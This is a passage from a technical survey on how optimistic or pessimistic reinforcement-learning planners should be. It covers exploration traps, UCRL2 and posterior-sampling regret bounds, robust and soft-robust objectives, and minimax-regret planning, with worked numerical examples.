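The method also keeps a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which Lin and colleagues describe as the behaviour that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues would count this as pessimism of their second kind. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty, scores fell on every data set they tested, by 5 to 79 per cent. On the hopping robot's medium-quality data, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty, their full method scored 108.5. Its models still predicted higher returns than the policy achieved, but the penalty kept the policy's behaviour close to the data.

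## Planning while learning: when optimism does well

When a planner learns while acting, its actions determine which data it collects. This gives optimistic planners an advantage that they lack when the data are fixed. A planner that overrates an action takes it and lowers its estimate after seeing the disappointing results, but a planner that underrates an action avoids it and so collects no data that could raise its estimate.

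### The pessimist's trap

Suppose a planner repeatedly chooses between the safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown one, and θ (0.2 or 0.9, equally likely) never changes. A pessimist with β = −1 takes the safe action, as it did when there was only one decision. The safe action gives no information about θ, so the planner's belief never changes and it keeps making the same choice. Its average regret is 0.2 per step, which was only 0.05 more than the Bayes planner's in a single decision, but over a thousand steps it adds up to 200. A planner that learns θ incurs regret only until it has learnt it.

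A neutral planner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it updates its belief after every attempt but always takes the action with the higher mean, without considering what it might learn. It starts with the unknown action. Each success multiplies the odds on θ = 0.9 by 4.5, and each failure divides them by 8. If the first attempt fails, the mean drops to 0.28 and the planner takes the safe action from then on. If θ is 0.9, the planner switches permanently to the safe action in about 20 per cent of runs, after the first attempt or a later one.

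| Planner | Average attempts if θ = 0.2 | Chance of giving up if θ = 0.9 | Long-run average regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (β = −1) | 0 | 100% | 0.200 |
| Neutral | 1.3 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Optimist (β = 10) | 3.3 | 1.3% | 0.003 |

In the bad case, where θ is 0.2, each attempt loses 0.3 on average, and the optimistic planner loses about 1.0 in total. In exchange, it almost eliminates the permanent loss in the good case.

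With a fixed β, the planner always has some chance of giving up too early, because enough failures in a row outweigh any finite optimism. Many learning algorithms avoid this by making the planner more likely to retry an action the longer it has gone untried. A Bayes planner that plans ahead needs no tilt, since it already includes the value of what it would learn from an attempt. Optimism is a substitute for that calculation that takes less computation.

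### Optimistic planning over a confidence set

The best-known optimistic planner is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It uses no prior and aims for the highest undiscounted long-run average reward per step, ρ*. Its cumulative regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the total reward it has collected.

UCRL2 works in episodes. At the start of each one, it builds a confidence set of all transition models reasonably consistent with the data so far. It then uses the best-case inner step at each state and action to find the best model in the set, and follows that model's optimal policy. The episode ends when the planner has taken some action in some state as often during it as in all earlier episodes together. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) gives the resulting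 limit on the number of episodes, SA(log₂(T/SA) + 1) for S states, A actions and T steps. With 6 states and 2 actions, the planner replans at most 208 times in a million steps.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version for K episodes of H steps each. Its set allows the next-state probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{S\log(SAHK/\delta)}{n}}$$

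where n is the number of times the planner has taken that action in that state and δ is the accepted chance that the set misses the truth. With 6 states, 2 actions, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, this is about 38/√n. Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the set rules out nothing until n reaches about 370. Until then, the planner treats the action as if it might lead straight to the best state.

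The proof that this behaviour has low regret starts from the planner's own forecast. If the confidence set contains the true model, the best model in the set promises at least ρ*. The planner's regret is therefore at most the amount by which it falls short of its own promise. That shortfall comes from errors in the transition probabilities at the states and actions it visits. Leaving aside random fluctuations and small losses when episodes change,

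$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \sum_t \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde T(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - T(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big]\,V(s')$$

where T̃ is the optimistic model and V its values. Large regret requires large errors at places the planner visits often, and those are the places where it collects the most data.

Turning this into a number requires a limit on how much V can vary between states. Jaksch and colleagues define the diameter D of a problem as the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. The key observation, according to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), is that V varies by no more than the true problem's diameter if the set contains the true model. A planner in a poor state could move to a better one in at most D steps on average, giving up at most 1 per step if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This option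 remains available in optimistic planning because the planner may choose the true model.

The rest is counting. After n visits to a state-action pair, the error there is of order √(S/n), and 1/√n added up over the first N visits comes to less than 2√N. With SA pairs sharing T visits, the total is largest when they share them equally, and is then 2√(SAT). Multiplying by √S and D gives regret of order

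$$D S\sqrt{AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. When T grows from 10,000 to a million, this bound grows about tenfold, so the regret per step falls to a tenth. The trapped pessimist's regret grows a hundredfold. The bound also holds with high probability in every model whose diameter is at most D, so it limits average regret under any prior over such models, including a wrong one.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT), which is a factor of √(DS) smaller than their bound for UCRL2. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, narrow this gap with confidence sets that adapt to the observed variance. Their bound is of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. If every action has only two or three possible next states, little of the gap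 remains.

The guarantee justifies optimism mainly for long runs, because the bound is too loose to be useful before then. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the bound on regret per step as 34DS√(A log(T/δ)/T). For a problem with 6 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 15, this falls below 1, the largest possible regret per step, only after about 430 million steps. Actual performance can be much better than the bound, and *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that tighter confidence sets substantially improve on UCRL2 in standard test problems.

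### Posterior sampling

A planner with a prior can explore without looking for the best model. In posterior sampling, it draws one model at random from its current posterior, follows the best policy for that model for an episode, updates the posterior, and draws again. In the example, it takes the unknown action exactly when it draws θ = 0.9. The probability of this is 1/2 at first, 1/9 if the first try fails, and 1/65 if the first two fail. It never reaches zero, so if θ is 0.9, the planner always eventually returns to the unknown action. The planner therefore avoids the trap, but its first choice has a slightly higher average regret than the neutral planner's (0.175 versus 0.15).

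Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy, who did much to develop the analysis, measure regret averaged over the prior. Given the data so far, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. As with UCRL2, the regret is then the gap between the planner's predicted value and the value it achieves, and the same counting argument applies. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) uses one family of confidence sets to analyse both methods. It notes that finding the best model in a set is generally intractable, even when solving any single model is feasible. Posterior sampling avoids this search because it only solves single models.

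Song and colleagues cite a bound of order H√(SAT) for posterior sampling with episodes of H steps. The bound assumes that the prior is correct, because a planner that samples from the wrong posterior no longer estimates the value correctly on average. UCRL2's guarantee does not require a correct prior.

### An exponential tilt with a regret bound

Brendan O'Donoghue's K-learning explores with the exponential tilt itself. The argument is short for a planner that chooses repeatedly among A actions. Write Vₐ for the unknown mean reward of action a and Fₐ for its tilted value with β > 0. The exponential of the largest value can't exceed the sum of all the exponentials, so

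$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V_a\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta F_a}$$

Now let the planner choose each action with probability πₐ proportional to exp(βFₐ). The right-hand side then equals the average of Fₐ under π plus the entropy of π divided by β, and the entropy is at most log A. Subtracting the reward that the planner expects to receive leaves

$$\text{average regret per step} \;\le\; \sum_a \pi_a\big(F_a - \mathbb{E}[V_a]\big) + \frac{\log A}{\beta}$$

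The first term is the amount by which the tilt overstates the chosen action, and it shrinks as the planner collects data on that action. If the belief about each mean is normal with variance σ²/n, the overstatement is βσ²/(2n). Over T steps, these terms add up to at most βσ²A(1 + log T)/2, while the second term adds up to T log A/β. The best β balances the two and gives

$$\text{total average regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2 A\,T\,\log A\,(1+\log T)}$$

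The longer a planner will act, the more optimistic it should be, because it has more time to use what it learns. For ten actions and σ = 1, the best β rises from about 7.6 for a run of 1,000 steps to about 61 for 100,000, while the bound per step falls from 0.60 to 0.076.

K-learning uses the Bellman equation to extend this argument to plans with many steps. It requires both randomness and optimism, and the same parameter controls both. For a single decision with a uniform default policy, the scheme of Grau-Moya and colleagues gives the same rule when α equals β.

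The Bayes planner still has the lowest average regret over the whole run, but the bound shows that with a suitable tilt, the loss per step keeps shrinking without the computation the Bayes planner needs.

### The learning grid-world experiment

In their second experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the grid-world agent learn where the chance tiles push it. The agent updates its belief whenever it enters a chance tile, and replans before every step. They ran the 300-step experiment with β = 0.2, 5 and 20 while keeping α at 12, and with α = 5, 8 and 12 while keeping β at 0.2.

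More optimistic agents explored more, measured by the number of times they entered a chance tile. A low α also increased exploration, because it made the agent's steps more random, but it could lower reward in the long run. The formulas explain this difference, since optimism largely fades as the agent gathers data while the randomness from a low α persists. For example, if a chance tile has two exits, worth 1 and 0, an agent with β = 20 and a uniform prior values the tile at 0.85. After 100 evenly split observations, it values the tile at 0.52, close to the true 0.5. However much data an agent with α = 5 has, it still takes an action that is worse by 0.1 about 61 per cent as often as the better one.

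Optimism did badly at the very start, when the agent with β = 0.2 had the highest reward. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the poor start to strongly optimistic agents persisting with bad policies. An agent that expects a tile to push it the right way needs several contrary observations before it changes its route.

After each update, Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated 10 runs of 2,000 steps in the agent's current belief model and plotted the average reward per step. The curves therefore show what the agent's policy would earn if its belief were true. The reward it collected in the actual grid can differ a great deal from this early on, when the belief is poor. The shaded bands show variation between the simulated runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the agent learnt again from the beginning.

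The experiment used only positive values of β, so it didn't include a pessimistic agent that could fall into the trap. It also didn't measure regret. The results are good evidence that a higher β sends the agent to uncertain tiles, but weak evidence about how much reward the agent gains or loses by going there.

### Optimism about what the planner can learn

A planner may face some uncertainty that more data will remove and some that it won't. Suppose θ is again 0.2 or 0.9, but after training an opponent will be able to lower it by 0.1. A planner that is pessimistic about both θ and the opponent assigns the unknown action a value of 0.1 and never tries it. A planner that is optimistic about θ but pessimistic about the opponent assigns it 0.8, tries it, and learns the true θ. If θ is 0.9, this planner ends up with an action worth 0.8 even under attack, compared with 0.5 for the safe action.

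The RH-UCRL algorithm combines optimism and pessimism. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) extends it to tasks with safety limits, such as merging into a lane where other drivers may refuse to yield. The planner learns how the next state depends on its own action and the opponent's, and keeps an error margin around every prediction. It chooses its own policy to do best against the worst opponent, assuming that every error within the margins is in its favour. It then chooses the opponent policy that would hurt the planner most, assuming that every error within the margins is against the planner. It plays the two policies together, so it collects data in situations where an opponent could do the most damage.

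Ganguly and colleagues prove that the planner's regret, measured in worst-case value, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But their bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. If the base is 3, this factor is about 59,000 for a ten-step episode. The method also requires the planner to control or simulate the opponent during training, which is easier with a traffic simulator than with real drivers.

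Other recent methods prepare for a change in the environment rather than an opponent. They compute the worst case over an uncertainty set around the estimated model, then add a bonus for actions with few observations. Song and colleagues list several, including a 2026 method whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. They object that the bonus is largest when data are scarcest. The planner's early policies may therefore not be robust at all, even though the policy it eventually learns is.

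### An attitude that changes as data arrive

Song and colleagues want the planner to be cautious while it learns, especially at the beginning. Their method evaluates each action at a quantile of the posterior, as their other planners do, but raises the quantile over time. The planner starts a new stage at random moments, on average every 1/(1 − γ) steps. At stage k, the quantile for each state-action pair is

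$$\max\Big\{\,1 - \delta\, r\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\ \underline\alpha\,\Big\}$$

Here r is the pair's number of visits divided by the average over all pairs, δ sets how strongly the planner responds to that ratio, and α̲ is the lowest quantile allowed. With δ = 1 and α̲ = 0.2, the quantiles are:

| Stage | Pair with twice the average visits | Average pair | Pair with a tenth of the average visits |
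|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the first stages, few pairs can fall far behind the average, so the planner is pessimistic almost everywhere. Later it becomes optimistic about the pairs it has neglected. Eventually all the quantiles approach 1, but the posterior is narrow by then, so a high quantile hardly differs from the mean.

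The regret proof again relies on the planner's estimate being at least as high as the true best value. Song and colleagues show that the probability of the estimate being too low at stage k is at most δSA ln(2k)/√k, so this becomes rare as k grows. The planner's average regret over the prior grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the early caution adds a term proportional to δ. Setting δ = 1/√(SA) makes that term the same order as the rest of the bound.

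Song and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of environment, averaging over 100 runs. RiverSwim is a chain of 6 or 10 states with a tiny reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end, which the agent can reach only by repeatedly swimming against a current. In the 6-state chain, a planner that always used the 0.1 quantile stayed near the start and earned little more than the tiny reward. In the 10-state chain, planners fixed at the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 quantiles all stayed near the start, and their regret grew in proportion to time. The 0.5 quantile is close to neutral, so a lack of optimism was enough to keep the planner there. The planner with the changing quantile reached the far end sooner than posterior sampling and had lower regret.

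The other environment is a small grid with a shortcut that usually drops the agent into a hole, with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in another. Climbing out takes five steps on average. Every quantile planner had lower regret here than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew a model with a safe shortcut and acted on it. Among the fixed planners, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, while 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. Moderate pessimism therefore helped where exploring often set the agent back and wasn't needed to do well. The experiments didn't include an optimistic planner such as UCRL2, so they don't show whether the early caution helps in RiverSwim or only does no harm.

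### The worst-case plan until the evidence rejects it

Another way to combine caution with learning is to follow the worst-case plan until the data contradict it. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, start by observing that a good learner is already robust over unlimited time. Suppose the true model belongs to a set and stays fixed for the whole run. If a learner's regret per step tends to zero in every model in the set, its long-run average reward in each model matches the best achievable there. Its worst case is the lowest of these averages, and no policy can guarantee more. This holds even when the transition probabilities at different states are linked, which otherwise makes worst-case planning hard.

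The drawback is that a learner keeps losing reward by exploring. If the true model is the worst case, the learner's total reward typically falls short of the guaranteed amount by an amount that grows as √T. Wang and Si's policy keeps this shortfall bounded. It works in epochs that double in length. In each epoch, it starts with the best plan for the worst-case model and tests whether the observed transitions fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the epoch.

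The test divides the likelihood of the data under a mixture of alternative models by their likelihood under the worst-case model. It rejects the worst-case model when this ratio reaches 1/p, or when a transition occurs that is impossible under that model. If the worst-case model is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most p. Wang and Si set p to 2^(−ζj) in epoch j, where ζ > 1 is a constant chosen by the designer. Since that epoch has 2^j steps, the expected loss from false alarms is at most 2^((1−ζ)j). With ζ = 2, these losses add up to at most 1 over all epochs.

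A stricter test delays the switch only modestly. Suppose one step of the plan fails with probability 0.10 in the worst-case model and 0.05 in reality. Each observation then adds an average of about 0.017 to the logarithm of the ratio. Reaching a ratio of 64 against this one alternative takes about 250 observations, and reaching 4,096 takes about 500. The mixture needs somewhat more because it spreads its weight over many alternatives.

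This policy can still get stuck on a safe action, as a pessimist can. In the example with the safe and unknown actions, the worst model has θ = 0.2, and the best plan for it is to play safe. Playing safe produces the same observations when θ is 0.9, so the test cannot tell the two models apart. The planner therefore plays safe for ever, earning the guaranteed 0.5 with an average regret of 0.2 per step. Wang and Si's bound excludes such cases because one of its conditions requires the plan to behave differently in every other model. Where that condition fails, a planner meant to keep regret low has to take the unknown action deliberately from time to time.

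### Where optimism fails

Optimism corrects itself only if the planner survives its mistakes and can use what it learns from them. Wang and Si give a minimal example in which it can do neither. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever. The planner doesn't know which is which, and it chooses once and can't go back. Any policy has regret of at least ½ per step in one of the two models. The diameter is infinite here, so UCRL2's regret bound provides no guarantee.

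When only the risky action is irreversible, optimism can lower the average reward. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while an untested one either gives 0.9 per step or destroys the equipment and ends all future reward. If the two outcomes are equally likely, trying the untested action gives an average of 0.45 per step, less than the safe 0.5, and learning the outcome can't help because the damage is permanent. If the damage lasted only one step, the planner could try the untested action once and then take whichever action was better. Over T steps, this would earn an average of 0.2T − 0.25 more than always taking the safe action, which is a gain for any run of two steps or more. A planner should therefore identify which actions it can undo before deciding how optimistic to be.

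Short runs also weaken the case for optimism, because the planner has little time to use what it learns. Suppose an unknown action has a 10 per cent chance of being good, with θ = 0.9, and otherwise has θ = 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.27, so trying it instead of a safe action with reward 0.5 loses 0.23 on average. Even if one attempt revealed θ exactly, the average gain would be only 0.04 per later step, so the planner would need at least six later steps to recover the loss. A strongly optimistic planner with a fixed β would try the action even at the last step.

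Finally, optimism relies on the true model being among those the planner considers. Ganguly and colleagues note that a planner's uncertainty provably guides exploration only if its error margins contain the true dynamics. Suppose the planner allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.9, but the true value is 0.55. On average, each attempt then moves the planner's belief towards 0.2, because a failure counts against 0.9 more heavily than a success counts for it. Any planner with a finite β eventually abandons the unknown action for the safe one, although the unknown action yields 0.55 on average and the safe one yields 0.5. From then on, it loses an average of 0.05 per step and collects no data that could reveal the mistake.

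## Choosing how far to deviate

How optimistic or pessimistic a planner should be depends on how wrong its prior is, which it can't observe. In practice, people set β or the size of an uncertainty set from something they can state or measure, such as a confidence level or results on held-out data. Planners that minimise regret directly don't need β, but they still need a set of models.

### The percentile criterion

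The percentile criterion replaces β with a confidence level c. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return y that it can promise with that confidence, given its posterior over models:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ \big\{\,y \;:\; \Pr\nolimits_\mu\big(V^\pi(\theta)\ge y\big)\ge c\,\big\}$$

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit Delage and Mannor (2010) with this approach and call it the most common robust objective for planning from recorded data. For the hiker, repeated fording is worth more than the bridge's 6 if θ is above 7/12. The probability of that is 69 per cent under her posterior, so she takes the bridge if she wants more confidence.

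A confidence level is easier to interpret than a β of −1, but the criterion depends on only one point of the distribution of returns across models. Suppose one policy returns 5.0 in every model, and another returns 5.1 in 95 per cent of models and −1,000 in the rest. At c = 0.95 the criterion ranks the second policy higher. It also gives the same score to a policy that always returns 5 and one that returns 5 in a tenth of models and 50 in the others. The optimisation problem is non-convex, so planners usually approximate it with an uncertainty set.

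### Sets that are larger than the guarantee needs

The usual approximation is to build a set that contains the true model with 95 per cent probability, then plan for the worst model in it. A planner can compute the set's size from sample counts alone, as in the confidence sets described earlier. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow) uses a formula of this kind. For the hiker's one uncertain action, with two possible next states and four observations, the formula gives a set containing every θ above about 0.01.

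A planner with a posterior can instead draw many models from it and widen a set around their mean until it holds 95 per cent of the draws. The hiker's central 95 per cent interval for θ runs from 0.28 to 0.95. At the low end, repeated fording is worth about −2.1. But high values of θ can't hurt her, so a set that leaves out only the lowest 5 per cent of the posterior still gives a 95 per cent guarantee. That set starts at 0.34, where repeated fording is worth about 0.3.

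The difference grows with the number of unknowns. Suppose a route has ten legs, and the planner's beliefs about their expected rewards are independent and normal, each with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The total then has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so it is above 24.8 with 95 per cent probability.

| Set of possible rewards for the ten legs | Probability that it contains the true rewards | Worst total in the set |
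|---|---|---|
| Every leg at most 2.57 standard deviations below its mean | 95% | 4.3 |
| Ball of radius 4.28 around the means | 95% | 16.5 |
| Ball of radius 1.64 around the means | 1.2% | 24.8 |

The smallest set almost never contains the true rewards, yet its worst total is exactly the 95 per cent guarantee. This is because the total depends on only one combination of the ten rewards, while the larger sets allow for errors in every direction. A planner that requires 95 per cent confidence should choose the route over a sure alternative worth 20, but it would reject the route if it used either of the larger sets. The same small ball works for any plan whose return is a weighted sum of these rewards. When returns depend on the unknowns in a more complicated way, the right size is harder to find and can differ between policies.

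### Mixing the average with the tail

Lobo and colleagues prefer a soft-robust objective, which combines the average return over the posterior with the average over the worst models:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[V^\pi] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_c[V^\pi]$$

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the mean return over the worst 1 − c share of models. The planner supplies posterior samples, a weight w and a level c. In the earlier example, the unknown action succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.9, equally likely, and the safe action gives 0.5. If c is one half, the worst share contains only the model with success probability 0.2. The unknown action then scores (1 − w) × 0.55 + w × 0.2 = 0.55 − 0.35w, so the planner switches to the safe action when w exceeds 1/7.

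Lobo and colleagues show that this objective is the worst average over a limited set of reweightings of the models. Each model keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of its prior weight and gets at most 1 − w + w/(1 − c) times that weight. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.95, no model can get more than 10.5 times its prior weight, whereas an exponential tilt has no such limit. The limits also don't change with the units of reward.

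With w = 0, the objective is the ordinary Bayesian average, whose forecasts are right on average if the prior is correct. Lobo and colleagues prove that with w above zero, the return is on average at least as high as forecast. In a simulation with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 observations, planning with the observed frequencies gave returns consistently below forecast. Planning with the mean model reduced the shortfall slightly, and averaging value over whole models removed it.

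With this method, the planner has to choose two numbers instead of one, and Lobo and colleagues say only that the choice depends on the application. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard. Their exact method handles only small problems, and their scalable method goes back to using an approximate robust decision process.

### Detection errors

Hansen and Sargent set the strength of pessimism by how hard it is to distinguish the tilted model from the original using data. The planner picks a trial β and computes the tilted model it would then plan for. It simulates records from both models, each as long as its real record, and counts how often a likelihood comparison picks the wrong model. An error rate of 50 per cent means the two models are indistinguishable, and a rate near zero means the planner could probably have ruled out the tilted model using its real record. The planner adjusts β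 until the error rate reaches a chosen level, such as 10 or 20 per cent.

Suppose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the original model, and the planner's tilt over outcomes lowers their mean by |β|. With n observations, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −|β|√n/2. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to |β| = 2.56/√n, which is 0.26 for 100 observations and 0.026 for 10,000.

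This is more pessimistic than "10 per cent" sounds, because the planner assumes a mean 2.56 standard errors below its estimate. At a rate of 20 per cent, the assumed mean is 1.68 standard errors below the estimate, close to a one-sided 95 per cent limit.

The method has the advantage of reducing pessimism automatically as data arrive. But according to Lam's analysis, a deviation that shrinks at the method's rate of 1/√n still adds to average regret in large samples. The test also measures only whether the data could rule a model out, so a model can pass and still be very unlikely given what the planner knew beforehand. The target error rate is also only a convention.

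### Held-out data

A more direct approach is to use part of the data to plan at several radii, then keep the radius that does best on the rest. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) simulate a buyer who must choose quantities of 50 goods to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. The planner uses four fifths of the 5,000 price lists in each data set, and the results are averages over 25 combinations of problem and data set. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the average prices, and its size is measured as a squared distance.

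In the tests with normally distributed prices, small sets gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost. Both costs rose once the set exceeded about 17 per cent of the size needed to hold 99 per cent of the training data. The sets that did well contained none of the price lists, so the formal guarantee, which covers only prices inside the set, did not apply to any of them. The ten-leg example showed the same effect in fewer dimensions. With 50 prices, a typical list is about seven standard deviations from the centre, but the cost of a purchase depends on only one weighted sum of the prices.

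Held-out results don't depend on that guarantee, but Kurtz and van Parys warn that they can mislead when data are scarce or biased. In the earlier inventory problem with ten past demands, the best order gained 0.09 on average over the neutral one, and the difference had a standard deviation of 1.8 across samples. The shop would need at least 1,600 fresh samples of ten demands for the average gain to reach two standard errors. Plans with many steps pose another problem, because records show what happened under the old policy, not what a new one would have earned.

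### Planners that minimise maximum regret

In 2009, Xu and Mannor, and separately Regan and Boutilier, proposed Savage's rule for Markov decision processes in which only the rewards were uncertain, according to *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017). Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard even with this restriction.

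A fixed policy's largest regret is harder to find than its lowest value because regret is measured against the best achievable value. The policy's own value is linear in the rewards, so its lowest value over a simple set of rewards is easy to find. The best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes regret convex in the rewards. The largest regret can then occur at any corner of the set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain rewards.

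Ahmed and colleagues also allow transitions to be uncertain. They replace the set with a finite sample of complete models, which preserves any links between states. They then use a mixed-integer linear program (a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to look for the single policy with the lowest maximum regret over the sample. If the policy can randomise, the program has to approximate products of probabilities and values with straight-line pieces.

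Because this scales poorly, they also try two short-sighted substitutes. Cumulative expected myopic regret adds up the expected differences between the highest immediate reward available at each state and the immediate reward received. This can favor a much worse action. If one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now but leads to a reward of 10, the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 1. With the other substitute, one-step regret, they look for a policy that can't be improved by changing it at a single time step.

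On an inventory problem and a disaster-rescue problem, planners that used the substitutes had lower maximum regret than the direct program. An exact minimiser couldn't have higher maximum regret than those planners on the sampled models, so the result probably reflects the direct program's approximations and doesn't show that short-sighted regret is a better goal.

Rigter and colleagues avoid this short-sightedness by planning with the stepwise losses that add up to a policy's regret. If ℓ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards, the regret of a policy π satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

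$$\mathrm{reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\ell(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}(s')\Big]$$

Adding the losses along a run cancels the best values at the intermediate states, leaving the usual definition of regret. To find a robust policy, the algorithm first solves every sampled model for its best values. It then sweeps through the states, choosing at each one the action with the lowest worst-case regret, where the worst case is the model that maximizes the loss plus the later regret.

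Rigter and colleagues state that this stepwise method is exact for rectangular sets, because Nature's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its other choices. However, each loss also depends on the best achievable value, which can depend on probabilities or costs elsewhere. Suppose a traveller must fix her plan before she learns any fares. A taxi costs 3 or 6. She can also walk free to the harbour, where a ferry costs 5 and a fishing boat costs 0 or 10. The maximum regret is 6 for the taxi, 5 for walking to the ferry and 7 for walking to the fishing boat, so the ferry is the best of these plans. The stepwise method assigns a loss of 2 to the walk, which requires the boat to cost 10, and a loss of 5 to the ferry, which requires the boat to be free. It adds these to get 7, although the boat can't have both fares at once, and therefore chooses the taxi. The stepwise total is still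 a valid upper limit on regret, but it isn't always exact.

When uncertainties are linked, Rigter and colleagues present the stepwise method as an approximation and improve it by making Nature keep the same model for n steps at a time. Multiplying n by a whole number never worsens the best achievable limit, and a very large n recovers the original problem. Computation grows exponentially with the number of states reachable in n steps, but not with the total number of states.

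They tested this on three problems:

- In a medical problem, a patient has 20 levels of health and receives one of three treatments on each day of a week. The planner faces 15 sampled patient types, and the test covers 250 random versions.
- In a rescue problem, an agent crosses a grid in which it knows only the regions that may contain swamps and obstacles. A move normally goes the intended way with probability 0.8. There are again 15 sampled models, with 25 random versions of each size.
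- In a navigation problem, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The 12 models are hourly forecasts of the currents, and there are 25 random versions of each size.

The method generally had lower maximum regret than worst-case planning, mean-model planning and the myopic measure. An exact program for fixed, non-random policies also did well, but it found no solution to the medical problem within ten minutes. With larger n, the method did better than that program because its policies could vary with the time step. On 100 fresh models per problem, it still did well on the medical and rescue problems, while the methods' results overlapped more on the glider problem. These results are good evidence that the method computes low-regret policies, but weaker evidence about the merits of worst-case planning, which has a different objective.

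### Regret against an existing policy

A hospital or a firm with a policy already in use may care less about the best possible policy than about not doing worse than it does now. Petrik and colleagues therefore measure each policy π against the existing policy π_B and maximise the guaranteed improvement:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta}\ \big[V^{\pi}(\theta)-V^{\pi_B}(\theta)\big]$$

Suppose the planner chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing policy, across all models in the uncertainty set. Keeping the existing policy gives an improvement of zero, so the largest worst-case improvement is never negative. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy therefore can't do worse than the existing one.

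The formula evaluates both policies under the same model, which matters when both can reach the same uncertain state. In the paper's example, the new policy earns 1 more than the old one at a well-understood state, and both then reach a state worth either +10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 whichever value that state has, and the formula gives this difference. A common test instead compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the old policy's best, +10, and rejects the change.

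Randomising can also help. Suppose one change gains 1 in the first of two models and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of one half in either model.

The problem is NP-hard even with rectangular sets, because the worst case must be a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the old one. Petrik and colleagues' approximation assumes that the old policy's transitions are known exactly, which turns the task into ordinary worst-case planning. This is reasonable if the old policy produced the data. If it didn't, the planner may overestimate the old policy's performance, and the guarantee of no harm no longer follows.

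In a grid problem modelled on customers using a website, the approximation gave the best results when data were scarce. It kept the old policy's action where the model was poor and changed it where the model was good. Planning with the estimated model alone could do much worse than the old policy. The data in this test came from random actions, so the approximation worked even though its main justification did not apply. In a battery-trading problem it did best in most cases, though that comparison averages only five runs.

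### Less cautious than the worst case, and sometimes too optimistic

A model in which every policy does badly can dominate worst-case planning, but it has little effect on regret because no other policy would have done much better. Minimising maximum regret therefore also takes account of good models, in which a cautious policy misses a large gain.

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses regret to study someone who learns from a source of unknown quality, because a worst-case learner would assume that the source is worthless and ignore it. Suppose the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner receives a single signal of 1. The right belief in state 1 is still 1/2 if the source is worthless, and 1 if it is perfect. The belief with the lowest maximum regret is 3/4, which has a squared error of 1/16 in either case.

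A planner can also give too much weight to missed gains. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and the planner's best guess for the unknown action is θ = 0.45, with any value from 0.2 to 0.9 possible. A planner with no concern for robustness would trust its best guess and choose the safe action. But the maximum regret is still 0.4 for the safe action and 0.3 for the unknown one, so a planner that minimises maximum regret takes the riskier unknown action if it must choose one outright.

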